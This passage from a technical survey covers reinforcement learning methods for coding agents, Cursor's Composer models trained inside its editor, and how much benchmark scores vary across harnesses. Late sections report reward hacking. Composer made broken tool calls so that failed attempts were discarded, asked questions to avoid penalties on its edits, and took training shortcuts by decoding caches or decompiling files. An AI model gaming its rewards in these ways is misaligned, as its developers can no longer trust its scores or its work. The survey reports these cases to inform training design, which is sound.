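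Keeping the original tokens, as the previous section described, doesn't solve this problem. It is still necessary, since KAT-Coder's developers found changed tokens in about 40% of samples with around 200 turns. To correct the remaining mismatch, Song and colleagues use a method from Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) that multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a truncated importance weight:

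$$w_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(a_t \mid s_t)},\; c\right)$$

Suppose the inference engine samples a token with probability 0.25 and the training engine recomputes that probability as 0.30. The token's weight is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. In a hundred samples, the token would appear about 25 times, but at the training engine's probability it would appear about 30 times. Counting each appearance 1.2 times corrects for the difference.

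The cap $c$ limits the influence of tokens with very large weights. A token sampled with probability 0.01 and recomputed at 0.30 would have a weight of 30, but a cap of 2 reduces it to 2. This weight compares two engines running the same version of the model, while the ratio $\rho_t$ in the clipped objective compares the model before and after an update.

Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in a trajectory would in principle be more accurate. But if each of 10,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.001, the product would be about 22,000. Song and colleagues therefore correct each token separately and accept some bias in exchange for less noise.

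Small differences between the inference engine and the training engine can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared vLLM with a custom inference engine whose probabilities matched the training engine's exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with each engine. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the matching engine, it rose to 0.753. In another experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average mismatch was small, but for a few tokens one engine's probability was nearly 2.7 times the other's.

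A fixed cap is a crude correction. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ratio depends on the token's probability as well as on the disagreement between the engines. If $p$ is the training engine's probability and $d$ measures the disagreement as a ratio of odds, the uncapped weight is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,d$$

With $d = 3$, a token at $p = 0.2$ has a weight of 2.6, while one at $p = 0.95$ has a weight of 1.1. A cap of 2 would cut the first but not the second, although the mismatch between the engines is the same for both. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a chosen constant, so the cap is tighter for more probable tokens. For all three mixture-of-experts models they trained, this cap gave the best average score across five mathematics benchmarks of the methods compared.

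*Beyond Precision* (2026) found that correcting for the mismatch with importance weights sometimes only delayed the collapse of training. Other methods reduce the mismatch itself, by using more precise numbers or by making the training engine choose the same subnetworks as the inference engine.

### The gains in ClawGym II

Song and colleagues combined the shared reward, the merged trajectories and the capped weights to train Qwen models through two real harnesses. They tested each model on ClawGym-Bench in the harness it had trained in:

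| Model | Harness | Starting point | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | OpenClaw | Briefly fine-tuned | 52.64 | 62.62 | 9.98 |
| Qwen3 30B | Claude Code | Original model | 37.06 | 51.87 | 14.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | OpenClaw | Briefly fine-tuned | 47.06 | 54.98 | 7.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | Claude Code | Original model | 18.54 | 42.05 | 23.51 |

The OpenClaw models had already improved through fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, but suitable recordings weren't available to do the same for Claude Code. The larger gains in Claude Code therefore don't show that it is the better harness for training. For the 30-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together added 17.51 points in OpenClaw.

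Training produced large gains in both harnesses. The trained 30-billion-parameter model beat an untrained 235-billion-parameter Qwen model by 8.14 points in OpenClaw and 6.28 in Claude Code.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

In the simplest training schedule, the system generates a batch of rollouts, waits for all of them to finish and then updates the model. This wastes machine time when training agents because some rollouts take seconds and others take hours, as MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) explains. If eight machines each run one rollout, and seven finish in 10 minutes while the last takes an hour, the machines do 130 minutes of work in 480 minutes of machine time. They are idle 73% of the time.

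Asynchronous training avoids the wait by continuing to generate attempts while the trainer updates the model. If the trainer takes whichever attempts finish first, the early updates come mostly from easy tasks, which tend to have shorter attempts, and later updates come from a cluster of hard tasks. MiniMax found that this can make training unstable.

Forge, MiniMax's training system, uses a compromise called windowed FIFO (first in, first out). The system keeps attempts in the order in which they started, and the trainer may take finished attempts only from a window at the front of this queue. MiniMax gives a window of 30% of the queue as an example. With 100 attempts, it works like this:

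1. The trainer can take any finished attempt from numbers 1 to 30, in any order.
2. If attempt 31 finishes early, it has to wait, even if the trainer has nothing else to do.
3. When the trainer takes attempt 1, the window moves to numbers 2 to 31.
4. If attempt 1 is still running after the trainer has taken the other 29, the trainer waits for it.

Widening the window keeps the hardware busier but moves the mix of tasks further from the original. Hard tasks can still arrive late, but the window limits how far behind they can fall.

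Asynchronous training also creates stale data. The trainer may update the model several times during an hour-long attempt, so different parts of the attempt can come from different versions of the model. GRPO makes this worse because an attempt that finishes early can't be used until the rest of its group is done. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each task once and uses PPO's value model in place of the group.

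Hou and colleagues divide the current model's probability for each token by the one recorded during the rollout, because keeping every old version of the model to recompute probabilities would be impractical. This ratio covers both the mismatch between engines and the changes to the model since the token was sampled. In their coding experiments, the trainer ignores any token whose ratio is below 0.2 or above 4.

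The method depends on an accurate value model. Hou and colleagues train theirs before reinforcement learning starts and then update it twice for every update to the policy. They also skip over tool results when calculating advantages, so the last token of one action connects directly to the first token of the next. Otherwise, the value model would have to make predictions in the middle of text the policy didn't write, such as a test log.

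On SWE-bench Verified, their Qwen model improved from 23.0% to 29.8%. A GRPO version with the same rule for ignoring tokens reached 27.0%, or 14 fewer of the 500 tasks. *Li²SAO* (2026) found that much of the single-attempt method's weakness early in training came from an untrained value model. It therefore starts with group comparisons and switches to single attempts once the value model is accurate enough.

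### Reading shared text once

Long attempts also make the update itself take more compute, because each call to the model repeats the history before it. Like ClawGym II, Forge merges calls into a prefix tree and processes the shared part once. It then calculates each sample's loss separately, which gives mathematically the same result as training without merging.

MiniMax reports that this makes training up to 40 times faster than processing every sample independently, not counting the time needed to generate rollouts. The figure is plausible for long attempts. Suppose the task prompt has 10,000 tokens and each of 100 steps adds 1,000. Separate calls would together contain 5.95 million input tokens, but the merged history has only 109,000, about one fifty-fifth as many. A trainer that already joins the calls of a conversation would gain much less.

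### Compaction as a learned action

Song and colleagues don't train the model on the calls that write summaries, even though a summary determines what information the model has for the rest of the attempt. To measure how much the summaries matter, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, kept the coding model fixed and varied the model that wrote its summaries. Success on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

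CompactionRL trains the model to write better summaries as part of the task:

1. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in the context window, the system asks the model to summarize its goal, completed work, unresolved errors and next steps.
2. The model continues with the summary and, normally, its two most recent actions and their results. This can happen up to three times in a rollout.
3. The verifier scores the finished task, and the summaries and ordinary actions all share that reward. There is no separate score for a good summary.

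Li and colleagues use PPO with one rollout per task. Compaction splits the model's output into segments, but they average the loss over tokens instead of segments so that a rollout doesn't gain extra weight by having more segments.

They discount later rewards, so placing the final reward at the end of every segment would make early work seem closer to success than it was. To correct for this, they multiply the advantages in each segment by $(\gamma\lambda)^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens the model generated in later segments. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.9999 and 10,000 tokens followed, this factor would be about 0.37. Song and colleagues don't discount rewards, so the factor would always be 1 and they don't need it.

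Li and colleagues tested several versions of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that they had first fine-tuned on another model's trajectories. All of them could use compaction during the test, which included 200 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
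| With compaction, but no training on summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |

CompactionRL originally reported a score of 66.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 7.0 points above the model without reinforcement learning. The revised result in the table reduces the gain to 6.6 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.7 of these, so including compaction in training adds about 4 points.

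The last two rows show whether the final reward can teach a model to summarize. Training on the summaries added 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. The summaries also grew longer and more detailed during training, whereas they became shorter without direct training. As Song and colleagues feared, a task's final result is a noisy measure of a summary's quality, but it was still useful for training here.

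The improvement depended on compaction. With a single 80,000-token window and no compaction, the trained model scored 57.3% on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as the 57.8% it scored before reinforcement learning. A smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, fell from 47.5% to 43.7% in the equivalent test.

CompactionRL compacts the context when the window is nearly full, which may interrupt the model halfway through an investigation. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let the model choose when to compact by calling a `compact()` tool. In the `stats.py` task, the model could do this after finding the faulty line and before editing it. Their base model rarely used the tool, even with instructions, so they first fine-tuned it on 1,052 trajectories in which a stronger model had corrected its timing, summaries and next actions. They then applied GRPO with only the test result as the reward.

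With AutoCompact, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30.4% to 32.2% after fine-tuning and to 39.6% after reinforcement learning. The same base model reached only 32.7% when the researchers trained it with CompactionRL, though that version had to compact at a limit of 16,000 tokens. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with reinforcement learning but no compaction, so some of AutoCompact's gain may come from better coding rather than better compaction. The trained model's score fell when the researchers ignored its calls to `compact()`, so compaction did help. But that model had learned to work with the tool, so the drop doesn't show that training without it would have worked less well.

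## Training a model inside the product it will serve

A company that knows which harness its users will run can train its model in that harness to reduce train-test mismatch, the difference between the conditions of training and those of use. For example, if the product's editing tool requires an exact copy of the text to be replaced, a model trained with a tool that accepts approximate matches will make edits that fail.

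The most fully documented case is Composer, a series of models made for the code editor Cursor. The company wanted the first Composer to be able to call any tool in Cursor's harness during reinforcement learning, according to the announcement quoted by Willison, a developer who writes about language models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, explains how this works in the next model.

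### From an open model to Composer 2

Cursor started from an open model that another company had trained. It considered GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and tested candidates on their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It chose Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token.

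The first stage was continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token, but mostly in code. Cursor used most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000, and finished with a little fine-tuning on coding tasks.

To test whether this stage helps later reinforcement learning, the researchers trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of it, then put each through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also earned more reward, but three versions of one model are weak evidence.

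### Running the real product during training

Reinforcement learning then took place in simulated Cursor sessions. The model could read and edit files, run shell commands, search the code by text or by meaning, and search the web. Its prompt had the same parts as in the product, including information about recently used files.

Cursor could run its own harness code, whereas an outside developer would have to capture the harness's calls through a proxy or write an imitation of it. Some of Cursor's tools depend on the company's servers, so the team maintained a second working copy of the product's backend for training, called a shadow deployment. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine on Anyrun, Cursor's internal platform, which can start more than 500 machines per second in each cluster.

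Anyrun also runs Cloud Agents, a feature that lets Cursor's agent work away from the user's computer. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk about Composer, Cursor was building this feature alongside the training system. A company that only trains models would have to build a platform like Anyrun for training alone.

The researchers deliberately made training differ from the product in some ways. They could check tool arguments more strictly than the product does, which encourages precise calls, and remove certain tools to make the model easier to steer. But they evaluated the model on a fixed version of the real backend and editor, so the scores reflect what users would get.

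### Tasks and rewards for Composer 2

Cursor chose training tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product, many of which public coding benchmarks leave out. Its users ask for code changes most often, but they also want plans, answers to questions, and help with version control or long-running jobs. As training progressed, Cursor chose harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by signs such as how many turns an attempt took. The model never trained on the same prompt twice.

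The reward covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. Other rewards cover coding style and communication, and product-specific penalties apply to behavior such as creating a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. The researchers also watched for new habits and sometimes added rewards to correct them. At one point the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments. It also tended to use only the terminal and ignore the other tools.

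Users don't want to wait for simple changes, so the reward includes a penalty for effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted sum of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and $k$ and $q$ control the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, chosen here for simplicity, the penalty is $2(\sqrt{1+x}-1)$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 3 adds 2 to the penalty, but raising it from 99 to 102 adds only about 0.3. An extra search therefore increases the penalty noticeably on a one-line fix but very little in an attempt with hundreds of calls.

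Such a penalty is most likely to discourage testing on easy tasks, where each call is penalized most heavily. The penalty also led the model to make several tool calls in parallel, which the researchers welcomed. KAT-Coder's reward, by contrast, penalizes too many parallel calls, so whether this habit is desirable may depend on the product.

Small penalties also explain why Cursor compares attempts within a group but, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are correct, and seven earn a reward of 1.00 while a slightly slower one earns 0.99. With the division, the slower attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only failure in the group. Without the division, it gets about −0.009.

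As in CompactionRL, Composer 2 writes its own summaries during long attempts, and the final reward applies to them too. Cursor found that this method consistently led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate compaction prompt.

### What Composer 2 gained

The company's main test is CursorBench, a private benchmark drawn from its own engineers' sessions. Its tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the median description has only 390 characters. In one task, a user complains that a scoring job reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to use both the code and the server logs, which contain misleading warnings, to trace the problem to a bug in a build tool.

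| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2, Cursor's harness | GPT-5.4, Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

In Cursor's harness, training added 25.3 points on CursorBench, 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 14.4 on Terminal-Bench. Kimi K2.5 had already scored 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual under its maker's conditions, 0.7 points below Composer 2, so much of the gain on that benchmark may come from better use of Cursor's harness. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 beats Kimi K2.5's self-reported score by 10.9 points, which is harder to explain by better use of the harness.

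The table compares finished models, so it can't separate the effect of training in the product from the effects of extra pretraining or task choice. Song and colleagues' comparison of OpenClaw with a simple loop is better evidence on that question.

GPT-5.4 scored higher than Composer 2 on all three benchmarks. Composer 2's advantage was its price. It cost about as much per CursorBench task as smaller models, or as larger ones set to low effort.

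### Composer 2.5 and the move to Grok

Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a new way to correct a single mistake in a long attempt. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the final reward barely reflects the error. The new method works on the faulty turn directly:

1. The trainer inserts a short hint before the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools.
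2. It calculates the probabilities that the model assigns to its next tokens with the hint in place.
3. It trains the model, without the hint, to move its probabilities on that turn towards the ones from step 2.

Suppose the model gives the missing tool a probability of 0.7 and a suitable real tool 0.2 without the hint, but 0.05 and 0.8 with it. The update moves the model's probabilities towards the second pair. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole attempt. Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as tool calls, so it can teach the conventions of a particular harness.

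By this stage the model was solving most of its training tasks, so Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In some, as in Reflection's, the model had to rebuild a removed feature. In one case the model took a shortcut by decoding a leftover type-checking cache to recover a deleted function's signature. In another it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring agents.

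The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second for both time and cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Cursor's next models came from a partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI business that SpaceX gained when it absorbed xAI. Moon (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 in July, in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. The model was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. But the company broadened the training beyond software to include science and office work, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*.

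According to the same announcement, an old copy of Cursor's code accidentally entered the training data, giving Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. A private benchmark is therefore less secure when its owner also collects the training data.

Grok 4.7, released in September, is a later example of training in a product's harness. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) states that the company trained the model to "natively understand" the harness of Grok Bot, an assistant for general work, and that this improved the model's conversation and knowledge work. The announcement doesn't give a measured effect for this part of the training.

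### Training on live user feedback

Even an exact copy of the harness doesn't include the person using it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains on the responses of real users. They argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, and that a model built to imitate users would introduce its own errors.

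Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users.
2. Software converts the users' behavior into rewards, for example by checking whether they keep an edit.
3. The trainer updates all the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through test suites, including CursorBench, to catch anything that has become worse.
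5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The short cycle keeps the data from becoming stale, but user feedback is still noisy. People discard good edits when their plans change and keep bad ones they haven't checked, so each update needs a large batch.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the new training, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These changes are modest, Cursor gave no margins of error, and the metrics don't directly measure correctness. The changes could still matter in a product that handles a very large number of requests, especially if repeated training cycles add to them.

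The model also learned to game the feedback. Cursor originally discarded interactions with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. This can happen without the model planning it, because training makes ordinary failed attempts less likely but doesn't penalize discarded ones, so their relative probability rises. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

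The systems described earlier that filter out malformed calls or whole failed rollouts to remove noise could have the same problem, because a model that can trigger a filter can learn to exploit it.

Composer also began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so asking a question instead of editing let it avoid any penalty for bad code. The share of responses with edits fell sharply, which Cursor noticed through monitoring. Cursor couldn't simply penalize questions, since a question is often the right response to a vague request, so it changed the reward to stabilize the rate of editing.

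Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating harder to sustain, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This is true of failures that users notice, but live training offers less protection against a hidden security flaw or a test that passes for the wrong reason, because the user may keep the edit and the model is then rewarded for it.

Longer tasks will change the feedback again. Most users now respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but an agent that works in the background for several hours receives fewer responses. Jackson and colleagues expect each response to be clearer, since the user will be judging a finished result. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which could learn from those organizations' use.

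### What other developers disclose

OpenAI has publicly described one tool that connects its Codex models to the Codex harness, `apply_patch`, which edits files using a format called V4A. A V4A patch marks the lines to remove and add, includes some surrounding lines to locate the change, and can cover several files. In many other harnesses, the model instead supplies the exact text to be replaced and its replacement.

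*Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's advice to use its exact version of the apply patch tool because the model "has been trained to excel at this diff format". OpenAI's *Apply Patch* adds that developers don't need to describe the tool's input, since the model can already construct it.

OpenAI's guide for developers moving to its Codex models recommends starting from the company's standard prompt and says its tools can greatly affect performance. It also warns against asking for an opening plan or progress updates, which may help other models but can make Codex models stop before the work is finished.

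These documents show that OpenAI trained its models on a particular editing format. It is reasonable to infer that the company also runs reinforcement learning through much of the Codex harness, but the documents don't prove this, because a model could learn the format from recorded examples or in a simpler training loop.

Anthropic's documentation for its text editor tool, like OpenAI's, states that developers don't supply an input schema because the schema is built into the model. This implies that Anthropic trained the model with the tool, but it doesn't show how much of Claude Code was present during training. Anthropic's study of reward hacking, discussed earlier, shows that the company has used production coding environments for reinforcement learning, though an environment isn't the same as a harness. Anthropic has also published work on harness design, including a system with separate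 agents for planning, building and evaluating an application, but that work covers how to organize models rather than how to train them.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released SWE-1.5 in October 2025. It said it had started from an open model, which it didn't name, and trained it by reinforcement learning through Cascade, the harness in its Windsurf editor. Cursor's approach is similar. The Chinese developers of MiniMax's models and KAT-Coder instead train for many harnesses, because their customers use many.

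### The commercial loop

A company that owns a popular product can use it to improve its model, and a better model attracts more users. Cursor learns from its product which tasks people want done, turns its engineers' sessions into benchmark tasks, and derives rewards from its users' reactions.

Developers can also build tests from a model's weaknesses. For one internal benchmark, Cursor looked for tasks where Composer had to read a library's source code or search the web, and turned the missing knowledge into questions. Cursor then used the benchmark to help choose the base model for Composer 2. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified problems and ways to check the solutions, and large groups of agents built and tested the environments. Cursor describes this as using the previous model to speed up work on the next one.

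Developers of rival harnesses don't have this loop unless they train models too. They can still adapt their software to other companies' models. Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor itself spends weeks adjusting its harness to a new model's strengths and quirks when it gets early access. A smaller developer may not have the early access or the staff to do this. It can adopt the model maker's prompt and tools, as OpenAI recommends, but that makes its harness more like the one it competes with.

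A company may also depend on a competitor for its models. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. Cursor (2026) expected the deal to provide the computing for stronger and cheaper models. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the editor. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI cited earlier contract disputes with Elon Musk's companies and set a deadline of November 12. OpenAI extended the deadline that day, and the companies announced a new agreement on December 2.

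Even after a cutoff, users could have kept some access by connecting their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices. The new agreement also strengthens protections on how the models and their outputs can be used. Its terms aren't public, but one likely concern is that a harness owner could collect outputs from another company's models and train a competing model on them.

By then Cursor had been renamed Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026) notes in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product kept the agent harness that had made it popular. Grok Build therefore offers SpaceXAI's own models, developed with the harness's makers, alongside models from companies that own competing harnesses.

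### Does owning both produce better agents?

Supporters of joint ownership argue that a model has limited capacity and shouldn't use it on work that its users don't need. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran the model during training, describe Composer as devoting all its capacity to software engineering in Cursor. Composer 2 achieves high scores at low cost, which supports this argument. A company that owns both the model and the product can also fix a problem wherever is easier, by changing a confusing tool or training the model to use it properly.

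The opposing view is that a larger general model will overtake a specialized one, even in the specialist's own harness. GPT-5.4 had already edged past Composer 2 on CursorBench. The figures for the newer Grok 4.7, in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, point the same way:

| Model | CursorBench 4.0 | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 46.3% | $2 | $6 |
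| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.8% | $10 | $50 |

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led by 5.5 points on a benchmark that Cursor designed, although it cost five times as much per input token and more than eight times as much per output token. For a user who needs the best result regardless of price, owning both the model and the product hadn't made up for the difference between the models.

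Cursor's decisions also suggest that specialization has limits. In June 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, called scale the only lasting competitive advantage at this stage, according to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. By then the company was training a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters from scratch, and a few weeks later Grok 4.5 was no longer focused only on code.

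However, a model can cover many subjects and still be trained in its owner's harness, as Grok 4.7 was with Grok Bot. Fable 5.1's lead isn't clear evidence against joint ownership either, because Anthropic also owns both a model and a harness. The lead does show that a strong model can perform well in a harness that another company built. A fairer test of joint ownership would be to train two copies of the same base model on the same tasks with the same amount of compute, one in the product's harness and the other across several other harnesses, then compare how they perform in the product.

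## How much one model's score changes with the harness

Part of Composer 2's improvement on public benchmarks may have come from better use of Cursor's harness. To measure the effect of the harness alone, researchers run a model with fixed weights in several harnesses on the same tasks. Their results range from no detectable difference to a gap of more than 50 points.

### Comparisons with large gaps

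An older example that people still quote involves GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) lists these scores:

| Harness | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 49.6% |
| OpenHands | 41.5% |
| Terminus 2, a minimal harness | 35.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 33.9% |

The gap between the first and last rows is 15.7 points, or about 14 tasks.

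Some newer open models have shown wider ranges. Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, reports an experiment with ten coding harnesses on SWE-bench Pro. GLM-5.2 scored between 23.2% and 52.4%, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B between 15.2% and 36.0%. The harnesses that suited one model didn't particularly suit the other. Ranking the harnesses by each model's scores gives two rankings with a correlation of −0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. With only ten harnesses, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.60, so moderate agreement is still possible.

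*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which adapts general-purpose harnesses such as OpenClaw to coding tasks, found more agreement between models on which harness was best. It ran each of seven harnesses three times with each of three models, and Hermes Agent had the highest average score with all three models. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), the benchmark fixes the prompt, budget and workspace, and changing the harness shifted scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as changing the model did (29.4 points).

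The largest gap comes from the same benchmark. Korolev reports that GLM 5.1 scored 19.1% in OpenClaw with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. The harness was the same, so the gap reflects how well the researchers connected it to the coding tasks. A poor connection can make a model fail most of a benchmark, even in a harness that works well elsewhere.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) compares seven harnesses on 300 tasks. Korolev gives a range of 23.8 points for an earlier version, which compared six harnesses on 106 tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) notes that the benchmark also found weaker models to be more sensitive to the harness.

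*How good is your harness?* uses statistics to separate the contributions of model and harness to scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It estimates that picking the best harness raises scores about as much as picking the best model.

### Comparisons with small gaps

Several comparisons of popular harnesses with recent models have found much smaller differences. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the repaired benchmark described earlier, includes one of the largest of these comparisons, which ran three open models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on all 642 tasks. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scores differed significantly between only one of the six pairs of harnesses (three per model), by 1.7 points. Across all three models, the task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

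*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Unlike earlier comparisons, it also repeated runs with the same model in the same harness. Changing the harness altered about as many task results as repeating the run. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median was 13% of tasks in both cases, according to *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026), an article about an earlier version of the study with five models. Where Liu and Han had enough data to set a limit on the difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 points. But OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another.

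The best harness for a model isn't necessarily its maker's. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 private tasks in each maker's agent software and in deepagents, a neutral harness. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's software and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's software and 54.4% in deepagents. The confidence interval for Opus's difference runs from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better in Anthropic's software, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

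*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) used 36 longer tasks in AI research and development, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order whether they ran in Claude Code, their makers' harnesses or OpenCode.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests the newest models in these comparisons, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, on chains of requests for the same codebase, where each piece of work builds on the last. No model completed more chains in Codex CLI, OpenHands or Pi than in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 stayed within 5 points of their mini-SWE-agent scores in every harness except Pi. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash did significantly worse in all three harnesses with more tools, by up to 29 points in Codex CLI. Its regression rate rose from 26% in mini-SWE-agent to between 36% and 62% in the other three.

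The harness has a clearer effect on cost. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research center, compares three harnesses on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro:

| Harness | Qwen3.8-27B: solved | Qwen3.8-27B: cost of all tasks | GLM-5.3-Flash: solved | GLM-5.3-Flash: cost of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 31 | $9.00 | 33 | $22.80 |
| Claude Code | 33 | $10.26 | 32 | $45.00 |
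| Pi | 28 | $10.16 | 32 | $45.00 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved one more task than the other two harnesses and cost half as much. Liu and Han found that the cost difference between harnesses ranged from under 10% to a factor of three or four, depending on the model.

### Why the comparisons disagree

A harness affects a model's score most when the model lacks something the harness can provide. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of one harness. The control kept the full conversation, while the other version shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. With a 20,480-token context window and 480 seconds per attempt, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks with the second version, up from 43 with the control. With a wide window, the two versions scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified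 and SWE-bench Pro.

Stronger models also seem to depend less on help from the harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its maker's harness. For the later Gemini 3 Pro, the scores were 74.2% and 76.2%. The settings weren't identical, so these scores are only rough evidence of a trend, but the results for GLM-5.3-Flash in BOBA fit it.

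Comparisons that include only mature, popular harnesses can understate how much a model's score changes, because they leave out the unsuitable harnesses that produce many of the largest gaps.

Averages can also hide differences between types of task. In Arjmandi's experiment, Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's software on 61 tasks in software projects and 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, so another experiment needs to confirm the difference. None of these comparisons shows how much of a gap comes from training the model in a particular harness.

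### Time limits, budgets and broken connections

Two runs described as "the same model in two harnesses" may differ in other ways. Time limits are a common example. In Arjmandi's experiment, the system canceled 81 runs at the time limit, though 22 of them had already produced a patch that passed the tests. Scoring every canceled run as a failure would therefore understate what the model had done, and would penalize slower harnesses most.

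Time limits on single commands have a similar effect. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* comparison, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds, so models using it had to run long test suites in the background and wait for the results. Pi and OpenCode had no such limit.

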